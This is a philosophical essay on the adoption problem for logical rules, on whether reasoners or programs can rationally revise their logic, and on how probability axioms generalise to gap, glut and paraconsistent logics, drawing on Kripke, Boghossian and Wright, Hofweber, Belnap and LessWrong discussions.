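- To adopt a rule rationally, someone who cannot yet use it must start using it because they accept it.
- They can do this only by making an inference from a statement of the rule.
- For some rules, making that inference requires the rule itself.
- Reasoners can rationally adopt any rule of logic.

Kripke and Birman reject the last claim. Most replies reject one of the others.

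### Which rules the argument covers

Modus ponens raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone who lacks it is told, "If you accept p and 'if p then q', accept q." They accept "It is night" and "If it is night, it is dark", so they meet the instruction's condition, but they need modus ponens to go from there to accepting "It is dark". Kripke thought the problem might also affect the law of non-contradiction and adjunction, the rule that lets us infer "A and B" from A and B separately.

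Most rules are not like this. In *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, Fiore (2022) imagines a student, Carrie, who uses modus ponens and universal instantiation but has never inferred "A or B" from A. A truth table convinces her to accept the rule by showing that "A or B" is true whenever A is. She then uses universal instantiation to work out that if she accepts "My name is Carrie", she should accept "My name is Carrie or 0 = 1". She accepts the first, so modus ponens gives her the second. Carrie can adopt explosion in the same way on a teacher's authority, even if it still strikes her as wrong.

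Cohnitz and Nicolai turn this into a general recipe. It requires modus ponens and a limited form of universal instantiation that they call schematic substitution, the ability to replace the letters in a pattern with particular sentences. They argue that anyone who speaks a language already has this ability, since a person who understands "Sam kisses Martin" can also understand "Martin kisses Sam". An intuitionist could use the recipe to adopt double negation elimination, the rule that takes us from not-not-A to A. She reads "if not-not-A, then A", replaces A with a sentence, and applies modus ponens. Adjunction is a borderline case, because a reasoner needs it to use the recipe if we join a rule's premises with "and", but not if we list them separately.

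On this account, the revisions that logicians argue about avoid the regress. Most of them remove something from classical logic, such as "A or not-A" or explosion. No new general law can be added to the part of classical logic that deals only with "not", "and", "or" and "if" without making every statement provable.

The recipe might also fail for some rules about truth, but for a different reason. To avoid the liar paradox, a logician may allow the step from p to "p is true" only for certain sentences, and on some theories no algorithm can identify those sentences. A reasoner could accept such a rule and be unable to tell when it applies.

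Fiore points out that by Birman's definition, a person can adopt only a rule they have never used, and someone who can do schematic substitution has already made some inferences by universal instantiation. His example is Barry, who applies universal statements about sentences to particular sentences but does not apply "All ravens are black" to particular ravens. Unlike Harry, Barry can get through lines 1 to 5, because they are all about sentences, so he can start drawing conclusions about ravens. Fiore calls this weak adoption. Birman's stricter definition suits the question of whether reasoning could have started with accepting principles. Weak adoption seems to be enough for a reasoner to change its logic, since Barry's inferences about the world do change.

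### Understanding the rule one is told

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think the original argument depends on assumptions we need not accept. It assumes that Harry must be able to make the inference before he hears the rule, but he might gain that ability along with the rule. It also assumes that to follow a rule, we must infer what to do from a statement of it. If that were true of rules of inference, every inference would require an earlier one, and nobody could complete any. People also seem to follow policies without such reasoning. A tennis player who decides to come to the net after a first serve and stay back after a second can do so without working it out again at each point.

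They replace the argument with one about meaning. Harry has to understand the statement we give him, which contains a word such as "all" or "every". If his understanding of "all" already commits him to inferring instances, he is noticing a commitment he already had rather than adopting a new rule. He is like someone who realizes for the first time that if town A is downstream of town B, and B is downstream of town C, then A is downstream of C. If his understanding of "all" does not include the step to instances, he understands our statement in the same limited way, and understanding it does not commit him to any new inference.

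The same dilemma arises, they argue, for any logical word that we must use to explain its own rules. Which words these are depends on what a language treats as basic. We can define "all" with "not" and "some", but then we must use "not" and "some" to explain their own rules. The dilemma could apply to every standard logical word, so the new problem covers more than Kripke's.

It seems too strong for a rule like double negation elimination. We can tell an intuitionist that from any sentence beginning with two "not"s she may infer the sentence without them. This instruction mentions the word "not" but does not use it, so she can follow it whatever she thinks "not" means. One might object that she would only be manipulating symbols. Cohnitz and Nicolai consider a similar complaint, that applying an explicit rule is not reasoning, and reply that our ordinary dispositions to infer also change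 when we learn that some inference was a mistake. If people can correct their intuitive reasoning this way, there is no obvious reason they could not learn to reason by a rule they first applied mechanically.

### Learning to infer by practice

A person can learn to infer without deriving the practice from a principle. *Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts, 2023) defends a Quinean view that inference is a skill, which people can rarely acquire just by reading about it. A coach could tell a learner which inferences to make, case by case, until the learner made them unaided.

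In *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, Williamson argues that accepting any theory consists partly in dispositions of this kind. Someone may say that historical events result from conspiracies, but if they never favour a conspiracy as the explanation of any particular event, they hardly accept the theory. Dispositions in logic have exceptions, as they do elsewhere. Williamson accepts that everything is identical with itself but is reluctant to infer that Satan is identical with himself, because he does not believe in devils.

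Evidence can change these dispositions. In one of his examples, a child learns to accept every instance of "n/n = 1" and "0/n = 0", then notices that 0/0 comes out as both 1 and 0, and restricts both habits. In another, a pupil learns on a teacher's authority to use mathematical induction, which proves a claim about all whole numbers by proving it for 0 and showing that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The pupil would give induction up if a later teacher said that mathematicians had discredited it. In a third, a philosopher named Phil becomes convinced that nobody can verify "A or B" without verifying A or verifying B. He trains himself to stop assuming "A or not-A" and imitates the way intuitionists reason.

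Williamson also describes how someone could regain universal instantiation. Supporters of free logic reject the rule's usual form because some names, such as "Satan", may refer to nothing. One of them might tire of the complications this causes and return to the standard rule by imitating her younger self. People can't make any of these changes at will, just as they can't make themselves believe they are ten metres tall for a reward.

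The remaining question is whether such changes are rational. According to Fairbank and Hlobil, someone who holds this view can say that if a person chose the principle rationally, the change of habit that follows is rational too, however it comes about. A critic will answer that this would also count a change caused by a pill as rational. But Phil's training differs from a pill taken by accident, because he trains on the grounds that he thinks there is a case for intuitionistic logic, and he could stop if that case failed. His change of logic is therefore responsive to reasons. Kripke's narrower claim still stands, since accepting the principle did not by itself give Phil the new practice. Training also helps only those who can reason well enough to choose it. Harry, for example, could not infer from "Everyone who trains with this coach reasons better" that he would reason better if he trained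 with the coach.

### Whether giving up a rule is easier

Harry has difficulty gaining a rule, but most proposed revisions give one up. Cohnitz and Nicolai say that in the simplest case a reasoner disregards the old rule, so there is nothing to adopt. The habit of using the old rule may fade slowly, and Williamson allows that some automatic reasoning may never change, just as physicists keep some instincts about motion that their theories contradict.

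Boghossian and Wright find a more serious obstacle for modus ponens and universal instantiation. Suppose Harry, now an adult who reasons normally, keeps running into trouble with a scientific theory. He collects evidence that the trouble will go away if he stops using modus ponens altogether. To act on this finding, he must apply it to each new occasion and conclude that he should not use modus ponens there, an inference that itself uses modus ponens.

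Harry could restrict modus ponens to premises that meet some condition. But the restricted rule still lets him draw the conclusion whenever the premises meet that condition, and he has to apply this rule without restriction. Fiore's Barry gives up modus ponens for the word "if" but keeps something very like it in his reasoning about entailment. Curry's paradox persuades him that p and "if p then q" do not entail q. He then stops inferring q from them because he follows another rule, that he should infer something by logic alone only if his premises entail it.

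Boghossian and Wright have a further argument about how a rule could come under suspicion. Suppose a theory and a logic together yield a prediction, the prediction fails, and a reasoner wants to blame one of the logic's rules, R. The reasoner must first be confident that the prediction follows from the theory by that logic. If checking this requires R, the reasoner has to trust R to have any complaint against it, which makes R "an unreliable witness to its own unreliability".

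Joshua Schechter suggested to Boghossian and Wright that we can learn something from a witness, Fred, who says under oath, "I am unreliable." If Fred is reliable, we should believe him, so he is unreliable. If he is not reliable, he is unreliable anyway. Boghossian and Wright answer that a failed prediction depends on many assumptions besides R. If R is sound, one of the other assumptions must be wrong, so the half of Schechter's argument that assumes R is reliable does not lead to the conclusion that it isn't.

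Boghossian and Wright accept that there is a way around this for most rules. We can add R to the theory's assumptions and check the derivation using only modus ponens and substitution. A critic of the distributive law, for instance, could then show that the law leads to problems without relying on it. We cannot treat modus ponens and universal instantiation this way, because we need them to derive anything from an assumption. They conclude that reasoners can adjust these rules but cannot coherently abandon them wholesale on the basis of experience, so Quine was wrong to hold that experience could overturn any part of logic. They add that the argument does not explain how we know these rules are sound.

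This leaves a lot open to revision. Intuitionists and most paraconsistent logicians keep some form of both rules, and Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that even the restricted modus ponens of Priest's logic LP can be used in their recipe.

### Hofweber's puzzle

Hofweber raises a problem for every rule a reasoner has. In his example, a classical reasoner's friend Iris recommends intuitionistic logic and argues against double negation elimination. The reasoner replies with a proof.

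1. Suppose "not-not-p" is true.
2. Then not-not-p. (from 1, by a rule for "true")
3. Then p. (from 2, by double negation elimination)
4. So "p" is true. (from 3, by a rule for "true")

So if "not-not-p" is true, "p" is also true, and the rule is valid. This proof has no premises, whereas Iris's arguments depend on philosophical claims that might be false. By the reasoner's own standards, nothing is more certain than a proof without premises, so the proof should always outweigh her arguments.

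But the rules for "true" in lines 2 and 4 produce the liar and Curry's paradox. Together with classical logic they prove everything, which seems to show that at least one rule is invalid. The reasoner therefore appears to have a conclusive reason to keep its logic and another to change it. Proving more things will not help, because Curry's reasoning can prove either answer. From the sentence "if this sentence is true, then I should not revise my logic", it proves that I should not revise my logic, and from a similar sentence it proves the opposite.

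An obvious objection is that the proof uses double negation elimination to defend double negation elimination. Hofweber replies that the proof does not assume its conclusion as a premise, and that a reasoner can only judge a proposal with the best tools it has. Hartry Field argues that once someone has put forward a reasonable alternative to a rule, we may no longer use the rule to defend itself. Hofweber thinks this argument would also rule out beliefs we are entitled to hold. Some philosophers hold that there are no tables, only particles arranged in the shape of tables, but we may still believe in a table we can see after hearing this view. Similarly, if someone tells us to follow our gut instead of thinking, we may still think about whether that is good advice.

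Hofweber seems right that the mere existence of an alternative is not enough. But the proof can hardly be strong evidence that a rule is good, because every rule passes the test, including bad ones. For example, a reasoner who used the fallacy of inferring p from q and "if p then q" could suppose that both premises are true, remove the word "true", apply the rule to get p, and conclude that "p" is true. Hofweber could reply that he is asking what is rational by the reasoner's own standards, and that we don't endorse the fallacy on reflection. But then the rule's support comes from the endorsement rather than the proof, and Iris asks the reasoner to reconsider that endorsement.

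### Keeping the rules and refusing some conclusions

Hofweber's own solution keeps both classical logic and the rules for "true". He compares "valid rules preserve truth" with "bears are dangerous", which is true even though a declawed cub is harmless. If we hear that a bear is nearby, we can infer that we are in danger. If we then learn that it is a declawed cub, we withdraw that conclusion but still believe that bears are dangerous. Similarly, a valid deduction entitles us to its conclusion by default, but we lose that entitlement when we recognize that the argument leads to both p and not-p. A reasoner can therefore accept every step of Curry's argument and still not believe in Santa. Such a reasoner accepts neither side of the contradiction, unlike a paraconsistent logician who thinks the liar sentence is both true and false.

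This fits how most people respond to Curry's paradox. They agree with each step, reject the conclusion and go on using modus ponens as before. Hofweber's view also lets mathematicians rely on a classical rule unless a contradiction turns up, while Priest's way of recovering classical reasoning seems to require them to show first that their subject is free of contradictions.

Williamson describes working mathematicians similarly. When they need a set of all the things that meet some condition, they assume there is one. Most of them vaguely know that this can't always be right, because of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, so they avoid conditions that look odd. This history also shows a benefit of exact rules, since specialists developed set theories that restrict which sets exist, and after some years mathematicians agreed that these theories blocked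 the paradoxes. Hofweber says that if we switched to rules without exceptions, we would lose deductive power and our conclusions would be no better supported. The switch could still have a practical advantage, because a reasoner with such rules would not need to wait for a contradiction to learn which of its proofs to discard.

Proof by contradiction is a harder test. To show that no fraction equals the square root of 2, a mathematician assumes that some fraction in lowest terms equals it, and derives that the fraction's denominator is both even and not even. She then rejects the assumption rather than the argument. The liar argument also depends on an assumption, that L is the sentence "L is not true", but nobody concludes from the contradiction that L must be some other sentence. A reasoner who follows Hofweber needs a way to tell these cases apart, and he grants that the matter deserves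 more attention.

It is also unclear what counts as one argument. The Curry sentence about Santa leads only to "Santa exists". Deriving "Santa does not exist" takes a different sentence, so Hofweber has to treat proofs about two sentences as the same argument. But if using the same rules makes two proofs the same, an ordinary proof by modus ponens could lose its force along with Curry's. A proof also can't lose its force just because another proof reaches the opposite conclusion. If it could, a logically omniscient reasoner would be left with no conclusions, because these rules allow a proof of the opposite of everything and the reasoner would know all of those proofs.

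The solution therefore works better as a description of human practice than as a guide for an ideal reasoner. People can rely on a sense of which sentences look suspicious, but a program that acts on proofs would need an exact test. Without one, it might act on a paradoxical conclusion before it found the contradiction. A program built to treat its rules as having no exceptions would also have to change how it reasons to follow Hofweber, and he says that kind of revision is never rational.

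### Programs with editable rules

An engineer can delete double negation elimination from a theorem-proving program and restart it. The adoption problem does not rule this out, because it concerns what a reasoner can do on the basis of accepting a principle. Boghossian and Wright see no difficulty in the idea that something could simply cause people to start inferring in a new way, and Hofweber grants that brain manipulation could change someone's logic without the change being rational. These arguments are about people, so extending them to software is an inference. If that inference is sound, the program did not change its logic for reasons of its own, though the engineer may have had reasons for the edit.

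The case is less clear if the program can edit itself. Suppose it compares several sets of rules, concludes that it would do better without double negation elimination, and rewrites its code. The new rules take effect when the code runs, so the program avoids the step where Harry got stuck. It could also install a rule it had never used, but it would still need its old rules to conclude that the edit was worth making. Without any form of modus ponens or universal instantiation, it could not apply a general finding about rules to its own case, so someone else would have to supply those two rules. For other rules, it could have reasons for the edit in much the same sense that Phil has reasons to retrain.

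Hofweber's proof would not settle whether such a program should make the edit. If the program had the naive rules for "true", it could also prove that it should make the edit. If it reasoned only in Peano Arithmetic, it could not state the proof in general form, because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. It would also face separate limits on proving itself sound.

Write-protecting the code would stop both the engineer and the program from making the edit. The program could still conclude that other rules were better, and it might act on that conclusion in another way, for example by building a successor that used them.

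## Whether one fixed logic can represent its rivals

A program whose rules nobody can edit can still study other logics. The sentences of a logic are strings of symbols, and its rules specify which strings may follow from which others, so checking a proof is mechanical. A classical program can predict what an intuitionist will prove, and it can run the intuitionist's rules as a subroutine whenever they are useful. A designer could therefore argue that an agent with one adequate logic never needs to change it, because the agent can describe every other logic as a formal system and use it as a tool.

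### Translating one logic into another

The argument has stronger support for some pairs of logics. In 1933 Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found a way to translate each classical sentence into one that intuitionists can prove exactly when classical logicians can prove the original. The translation puts "not-not" in front of every simple sentence and leaves "not", "and" and "if" unchanged. It replaces "X or Y" with "not (not-X and not-Y)", after translating X and Y. For example, if A is a simple sentence, "A or not-A" becomes "not (not-not-not-A and not-not-not-not-A)".

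1. A becomes not-not-A.
2. Not-A becomes not-not-not-A. Call this sentence B.
3. "A or not-A" becomes "not (B and not-B)", because B is the negation of the translated A, and not-B is the negation of the translated not-A.
4. Suppose B and not-B. This is a contradiction, so not (B and not-B).

Intuitionists accept line 4 because for them a proof of not-X is a derivation of a contradiction from X. So they can prove the translation of a law they do not accept.

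The same method works for arithmetic, and some theorems carry over unchanged. If Peano Arithmetic proves that a program halts on every input, its intuitionistic counterpart proves it too. Others become weaker. A classical proof that some number has a property may turn into a proof that not every number lacks it, which need not help an intuitionist find such a number.

Classical logicians can in turn represent intuitionistic logic by reasoning about stages of investigation. They count not-A as holding at a stage only if A fails there and at every later stage, so "A or not-A" fails at any stage before A first holds. A classical reasoner can work this out and still believe that every sentence either holds at a given stage or doesn't.

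Second-order logic, which generalizes over properties as well as objects, can also be translated into first-order logic, which generalizes only over objects. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 LessWrong post *Second-Order Logic* explains that the usual proof rules for second-order logic yield the same theorems as a first-order logic with two sorts of object, individuals and collections, and some axioms about which collections exist. A further translation removes the sorts. If ships are one sort, "every ship floats" becomes "for everything, if it is a ship, it floats". *Constructive proofs for the standard translation of many-sorted to unsorted predicate logic* (Oddsson 2026) points out that earlier constructive proofs that this translation is correct failed for languages with an equals sign. It gives two new proofs, one of which repairs a gap in Jacques Herbrand's 1930 dissertation. Constructive proofs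 matter here because they supply a method that an agent could run to convert proofs.

### Computing a paraconsistent logic

The reasoning we use to describe and assess a logic is its metatheory, and a paraconsistent logic can have a classical metatheory. In Priest's LP, for example, we can give a sentence the value 1 if it is only true, 0 if it is only false, and ½ if it is both. *In defence of dialetheism* lists the usual rules for these values. "A and B" gets the lower of the values of A and B, "A or B" gets the higher, and not-A gets 1 minus the value of A. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion has a value of at least ½ in every row of the truth table where all the premises do.

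With two letters there are nine rows. A row can refute an inference to B only if B has the value 0, so we need to check only three.

| A | B | not-A | A and not-A | A or B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, "A and not-A" has the value ½ and B has 0, so the contradiction does not entail B. The same row is a counterexample to inferring B from "A or B" and "not-A". If we delete every row that contains ½, both inferences become valid, as they are in classical logic. One short program can therefore compute either logic. An argument with ten letters needs 59,049 rows, which is little work for a computer. Once sentences contain "every" and "some", no program can decide every question of entailment in either logic.

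This calculation uses no paraconsistent reasoning. Each sentence gets exactly one value in each row, and each entailment either holds or fails. Someone who thinks the theory of truth itself contains true contradictions may object that the table misdescribes the logic. Logicians who have tried to rebuild the theory of truth, validity and proof using only paraconsistent reasoning have met serious technical difficulties.

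### Using a logic without believing in it

Yudkowsky's post *Second-Order Logic* asked which logic an AI should think in, and several commenters debated whether the choice matters. Johnicolas argued that if two logics can each encode the other, asking which one a machine is "really" using is hair-splitting. Abram Demski agreed up to a point but gave an example of what an encoding can lose. In first-order logic, two statements that share no predicates are independent, so learning one gives no information about the other. This guarantee is lost when we encode second-order logic in first-order logic, because nearly every statement then uses the same relation of membership in a collection.

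Rob Bensinger wanted an AI to be somewhat sceptical of its own basic rules. His extreme case was Sylvan's Box, which comes from a short story by Priest and is both empty and not empty. Bensinger thought an AI that found such a box should come to accept dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, even if its programmers had given it classical logic. He acknowledged that building an AI able to do this might not be worth it.

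Demski replied that a classical AI could already do much of this. It could add a separate predicate, "counter-empty", and choose any rules to connect it with "empty". It could then believe that the box is both empty and counter-empty without contradicting itself, because "counter-empty" does not mean "not empty". Demski argued that a classical reasoner would do fine even if the world followed paraconsistent logic, because encoding that logic isn't hard.

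Bensinger objected that the AI could not know in advance which negations to treat this way, and that a single early mistake would lead a classical reasoner to believe everything. Demski had in mind a system that considers many theories and uses contradictions to eliminate them. That would deal with a contradiction inside one of the theories, but not with one in the assumptions the system uses to compare the theories.

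Demski also wondered what it would mean to reason with a paraconsistent logic while believing a classical one. Bensinger guessed that over 99 percent of people who use paraconsistent logics do this or something close to it. When they reach a contradiction, they try to find its source and isolate it rather than conclude that the world is contradictory. Beall, Hughes and Vandegrift (2013), in *Glutty theories and the logic of antinomies*, describe a relatively standard motive for this, which is that we will probably end up with some inconsistent beliefs or theories and want to be able to reason from them without every statement following from them.

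It is less clear whether this motive calls for a paraconsistent logic at all. *What You Don't Need Paraconsistency or Pluralism For* (2008), the abstract of a talk, supports the view that someone committed to classical logic alone can handle such cases. In *First Order Logic*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, one contributor argued that computer science must move beyond classical logic because practical theories are pervasively inconsistent. Another asked whether people who build applications really abandon classical logic, or think classically and find ways to contain the bad information.

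The best-known proposal for a machine is Nuel Belnap's *A Useful Four-Valued Logic* (1977), which describes a logic for a computer that answers questions by drawing inferences from a database. For each simple sentence, the computer records whether anyone has told it the sentence is true and whether anyone has told it the sentence is false. This gives four possible values: told true only, told false only, told both, and told neither. Negation swaps the two records. "A and B" counts as told true if both A and B do, and as told false if either does. Conflicting reports about A therefore do not change the value of an unrelated sentence B. If nobody has told the computer anything about A, "A or not-A" also has the value "told neither", so it is not a law of this logic, though it is a law of LP.

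In *How a Computer Should Think*, published the same year, Belnap treats a logic as a tool for inference and proposes only that his four-valued logic "should sometimes be used". A classical programmer can accept that. The four values are the combinations of two ordinary facts: whether someone has reported A, and whether someone has reported not-A. Keeping these facts separate is much like adding "counter-empty" alongside "empty". Middelburg (2023), in *Belnap-Dunn Logic and Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases with Null Values*, applies an extended version of the logic to databases with contradictory entries and gaps.

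### A database that holds both A and not-A

Suppose a hospital's database records from one clinic that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and from another that the same patient is not. It also records that a vaccine is in fridge 1 or fridge 2, and that it is not in fridge 1. If a program that uses classical logic treats all four entries as premises, it can derive that the vaccine is in fridge 2. It can also derive that the vaccine is not in fridge 2 and that every patient should go home today, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement.

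With LP or Belnap's logic, the program avoids the absurd conclusions, but it also can't draw the useful one, that the vaccine is in fridge 2, because the step from "A or B" and "not-A" to B is invalid in both logics.

Adaptive logics are designed to avoid this loss. They combine a strong logic, usually classical, with a weaker paraconsistent one. The program reasons classically and labels each line of a proof with the premises whose consistency that line depends on. If it finds a contradiction, it marks the premises responsible, withdraws the classical conclusions it drew from them, and from then on applies only the weaker logic to those premises. In the hospital, the program would isolate the entries about the allergy and still infer that the vaccine is in fridge 2. If a new entry put the vaccine in fridge 1, the program would withdraw that inference. In general, no program can list exactly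 the conclusions that will never be withdrawn, so an agent may act on a conclusion that it later has to withdraw.

A designer who wants to keep a classical core can have the program store reports instead of premises. "One clinic reported A" and "another clinic reported not-A" are consistent, and both are true. The core then uses a truth table to show that, in LP, the reported sentences entail both A and not-A but do not entail that every patient should go home. The core has only proved facts about LP, so the program still needs a rule that connects these facts to what it does.

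Under one possible rule, the core would believe whatever the reports entail in LP. It would then believe both A and not-A, and explosion would follow. Under another, it would act on these conclusions without believing them. This prevents explosion, but if the pharmacy withholds penicillin from patients who are allergic and releases it to those who are not, the program will try to do both. Someone has to add a policy for conflicts, such as withholding the drug when in doubt, because LP does not supply one. The preface to *Reasoning with Inconsistent Information*, a thesis on Belnap's logic and its extensions, warns readers that they will learn very little from it about reasoning with such information. Under a third rule, the core would estimate each clinic's reliability and decide from that. LP would then help organize the data, and the agent would remain a classical reasoner.

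The program contains the same truth tables in all three cases, but LP determines what it does about patients under the second rule, and classical reasoning determines this under the third. The logic a program has adopted is the one that determines which conclusions it acts on, so a program can represent a rival logic perfectly without adopting it.

The same distinction applies to translations. Suppose switch 1 works if a certain program halts, and switch 2 works if it never halts. An agent will pay a dollar for access to the switches if it can prove that switch 1 works or switch 2 works. A classical agent can prove this immediately, so it pays. An intuitionistic agent can prove the Gödel-Gentzen translation of this claim, which amounts to saying that the switches do not both fail, but it cannot prove the original claim without finding out whether the program halts. It therefore does not pay,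 even though each agent can predict what the other will prove.

We could change the intuitionistic agent so that it also pays when it proves the translated sentence. It would then behave like the classical agent, and Johnicolas would be right that asking which logic its inner workings "really" use is hair-splitting. But it would behave classically because we changed what it acts on, not because a translation exists.

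### A fixed core with revisable layers

This suggests giving the agent a small fixed core that checks proofs and computes what other systems entail, as proof-checking programs already do. The agent stores the rules for handling a database, a branch of mathematics or a physical theory as data in outer layers. It can then replace a classical layer with an intuitionistic one if the evidence favours it, without changing the core. This design also avoids the adoption problem, because the core applies the new rules by following instructions.

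The layers cannot protect the agent from a fault in the core. If a classical core contained a contradiction, the agent could prove anything in it, including the false claim that no row of LP's truth table refutes explosion. The agent could then no longer rely on the core's proofs about the paraconsistent layer, even though that layer was meant to keep contradictions from spreading. A small core reduces this risk because it has fewer assumptions that can conflict.

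A designer could instead put the paraconsistent logic in the core. Priest has proposed a similar arrangement, in which LP is permanent and classical reasoning is a default on top. The default considers only valuations with as few contradictions as the premises allow. Given the two statements about the vaccine, some valuations contain no contradiction, and on all of those the vaccine is in fridge 2. If a third premise puts it in fridge 1, a contradiction is unavoidable and the conclusion no longer follows. Beall (2012), in *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, argues that this combined system is either plainly unsuitable as a universal logic or has no clear role.

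We can't choose a core by its ability to represent rivals, because several logics have that ability. Classical logicians can describe intuitionistic logic, and intuitionists can translate classical logic. Agreement between rivals may be a better guide. Intuitionists accept "A or not-A" when a finite calculation can settle A, so they can accept the nine-row table, as can most paraconsistent logicians. A core limited to such calculations would be hard to dispute, but it would leave much about other logics unproved. Set theory can prove more, though it also assumes far more. As Yudkowsky's post explains, it can represent sentences and models as sets and prove that classical rules never lead from truth to falsehood in such a model.

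Demski favoured the most expressive logic available, so that it could encode as many others as possible. Bensinger agreed only within reason, because added expressive power has drawbacks and might let an AI formulate meaningless claims. If we weigh these considerations against each other, we are again choosing a logic by its virtues, and we again have to decide which logic to use for the weighing. The result might change as new arguments appear, so it does not justify fixing the core permanently.

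People can analyse an agent more easily if its core logic never changes, which is a practical reason to fix that logic anyway. But the agent might then find evidence against its core logic and be unable to use that evidence. Suppose an agent with a classical core compares logics by Priest's scoring method and finds that LP gets the highest total. It can store this as a true statement about the scores and go on reasoning classically, because no rule connects the statement to how it reasons.

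## How the rules of probability depend on the logic

An agent that changed its logic would also have to change its credences, because the probability axioms require certainty in every logical truth and, when two sentences cannot both be true, require the credence that one or the other is true to equal the sum of the credences in each. The usual theory uses classical logic to determine which sentences are logical truths and which pairs cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists versions of the certainty requirement that cover the truths of propositional logic, all logical truths or all necessary truths.

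Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, gives the example of Patchy, a colour swatch on the border between red and orange. Someone who thinks there is no fact about whether Patchy is red may doubt the sentence "Patchy is red or Patchy is not red", but the classical probability axioms require certainty in it. Even someone who is undecided about such cases has a reason to be less than certain of it. Williams thinks it would be "madness" to reject classical logic and keep a probability theory based on it.

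### The generalized Dutch book theorem

To apply the Dutch book argument to other logics, we need to know what a one-dollar ticket on a sentence pays under each valuation. In classical logic, it pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Other logics may have further valuations, and under some of them a ticket may pay a fraction of a dollar.

Suppose an agent has credence B(A) in each sentence A and buys s tickets on A for B(A) each. If V is the actual valuation, the agent gains s × (V(A) − B(A)). A negative s means the agent sells tickets. A Dutch book is a finite list of sentences and stakes s for which these gains add up to less than zero on every valuation.

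*A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris 2001) gives a general proof of the Dutch book argument and applies it to modal, intuitionistic and paraconsistent logics. Jan Kühr and Daniele Mundici proved a broader version in 2007. *Betting on Quantum Objects* (Steeger 2017) states their result as follows: credences permit no Dutch book if and only if they lie in the closed convex hull of the valuations.

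The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the valuations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For two sentences, we can plot each valuation as a point on paper, and the hull is everything on or inside a rubber band stretched around the points. "Closed" means that the hull includes any credences that weighted averages approach without reaching. This matters only when there are infinitely many valuations, and the theorem then also requires the set of valuations to be closed.

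For the first half of the proof, suppose the credences are a weighted average of valuations. If we average the agent's gains with the same weights, the result is zero for any stakes, because the average payment on each ticket equals its price. Numbers that are all negative cannot average to zero, so the agent does not lose on every valuation. For the second half, suppose the credences lie outside the hull. We can then draw a straight line (or, for more sentences, a plane or its equivalent) with the credences on one side and all the valuations on the other. A bookmaker can use the direction of the line to choose stakes that make the agent lose on every valuation.

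With classical valuations, the theorem gives the ordinary axioms. Every valuation assigns 0 or 1, so no average is below 0. A logical truth has the value 1 on every valuation, so its average is 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" always equals the value of A plus the value of B, and averaging preserves that sum. Conversely, if credences over finitely many simple sentences obey the axioms, we can recover the weights, because the weight of a valuation is the credence in the sentence that describes it completely, such as "A and not-B".

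### Gaps, gluts and half-truths

Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in A and 0.3 in not-A. If we write a valuation as a pair, with the value of A first and the value of not-A second, the classical valuations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A bookmaker buys a ticket on each sentence from the agent for 30 cents, and each ticket pays one dollar if its sentence is true. The agent receives 60 cents and must pay out one dollar on either valuation, so it is certain to lose 40 cents.

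If A might be neither true nor false, and a ticket on such a sentence pays nothing, there is also a gap valuation, (0, 0). On this valuation the agent keeps the 60 cents, so the loss is no longer certain. No other choice of stakes produces a sure loss either, because the credences are now a weighted average of valuations:

0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 0) = (0.3, 0.3).

A glut valuation, (1, 1), has the opposite effect and allows credences in A and not-A to sum to more than 1. Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 in A and 0.7 in not-A. Classically, buying both tickets costs $1.50 and returns $1. If A might be both true and false, both tickets might pay, and the agent would gain 50 cents. These credences equal 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 1), so they are coherent. But the agent with credences of 0.3 and 0.3 still loses money if gluts are allowed, because it sells both tickets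 for a total of 60 cents and at least one of them always pays $1.

Some logicians treat the third value as half-true, so both tickets pay 50 cents. This table shows the effect of adding each kind of valuation to the classical ones.

| Valuation added | Credence in A plus credence in not-A | Credence in "A or not-A" | Credence in "A and not-A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | exactly 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap (0, 0) | at most 1 | equal to the sum | 0 |
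| Glut (1, 1) | at least 1 | 1 | the sum minus 1 |
| Half-truth (½, ½) | exactly 1 | from ½ to 1 | from 0 to ½ |

Gluts, in Priest's logic LP, are sentences that are both true and false. LP's truth table marks them ½, but that number is only a label, and a betting ticket on a glut pays the full dollar here.

An agent that allows both gaps and gluts can have any credence in A together with any credence in not-A. Some constraints remain. For example, its credence in "A and B" cannot exceed its credence in A. Childers, Majer and Milne (2021), in *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery*, use Belnap's four values to model laboratory reports. A laboratory may report nothing because its equipment broke down, or report contradictory results because its equipment is faulty. They show how to interpret probabilities over this logic both as frequencies and as betting prices.

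For many logics, one set of axioms is enough. Williams describes a theorem by Paris that applies when tickets pay either 0 or 1, a ticket on "A and B" pays exactly when both separate tickets would, and a ticket on "A or B" pays exactly when at least one would. It also assumes that A entails B just when a ticket on B always pays at least as much as one on A. The coherent credences are then exactly those that meet three conditions:

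1. Logical truths have credence 1, and sentences that entail everything have credence 0.
2. If A entails B, the credence in B is at least as high as the credence in A.
3. The credences in "A or B" and "A and B" add up to the same total as the credences in A and B.

We can word the rules of probability the same way for classical logic, LP, the gap logic and a suitable version of intuitionistic logic. A reasoner who moved between these logics would keep the form of its probability theory and change only what "entails" means in it.

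Other logics need different probability axioms. On supervaluationism, a popular account of vagueness, a sentence is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "Patchy is red or Patchy is not red" passes this test, although neither half does. A reasoner could therefore have credence 1 in the whole sentence and 0 in each half, which violates the third condition. The coherent credences are then Dempster-Shafer belief functions, which statisticians use to represent incomplete evidence.

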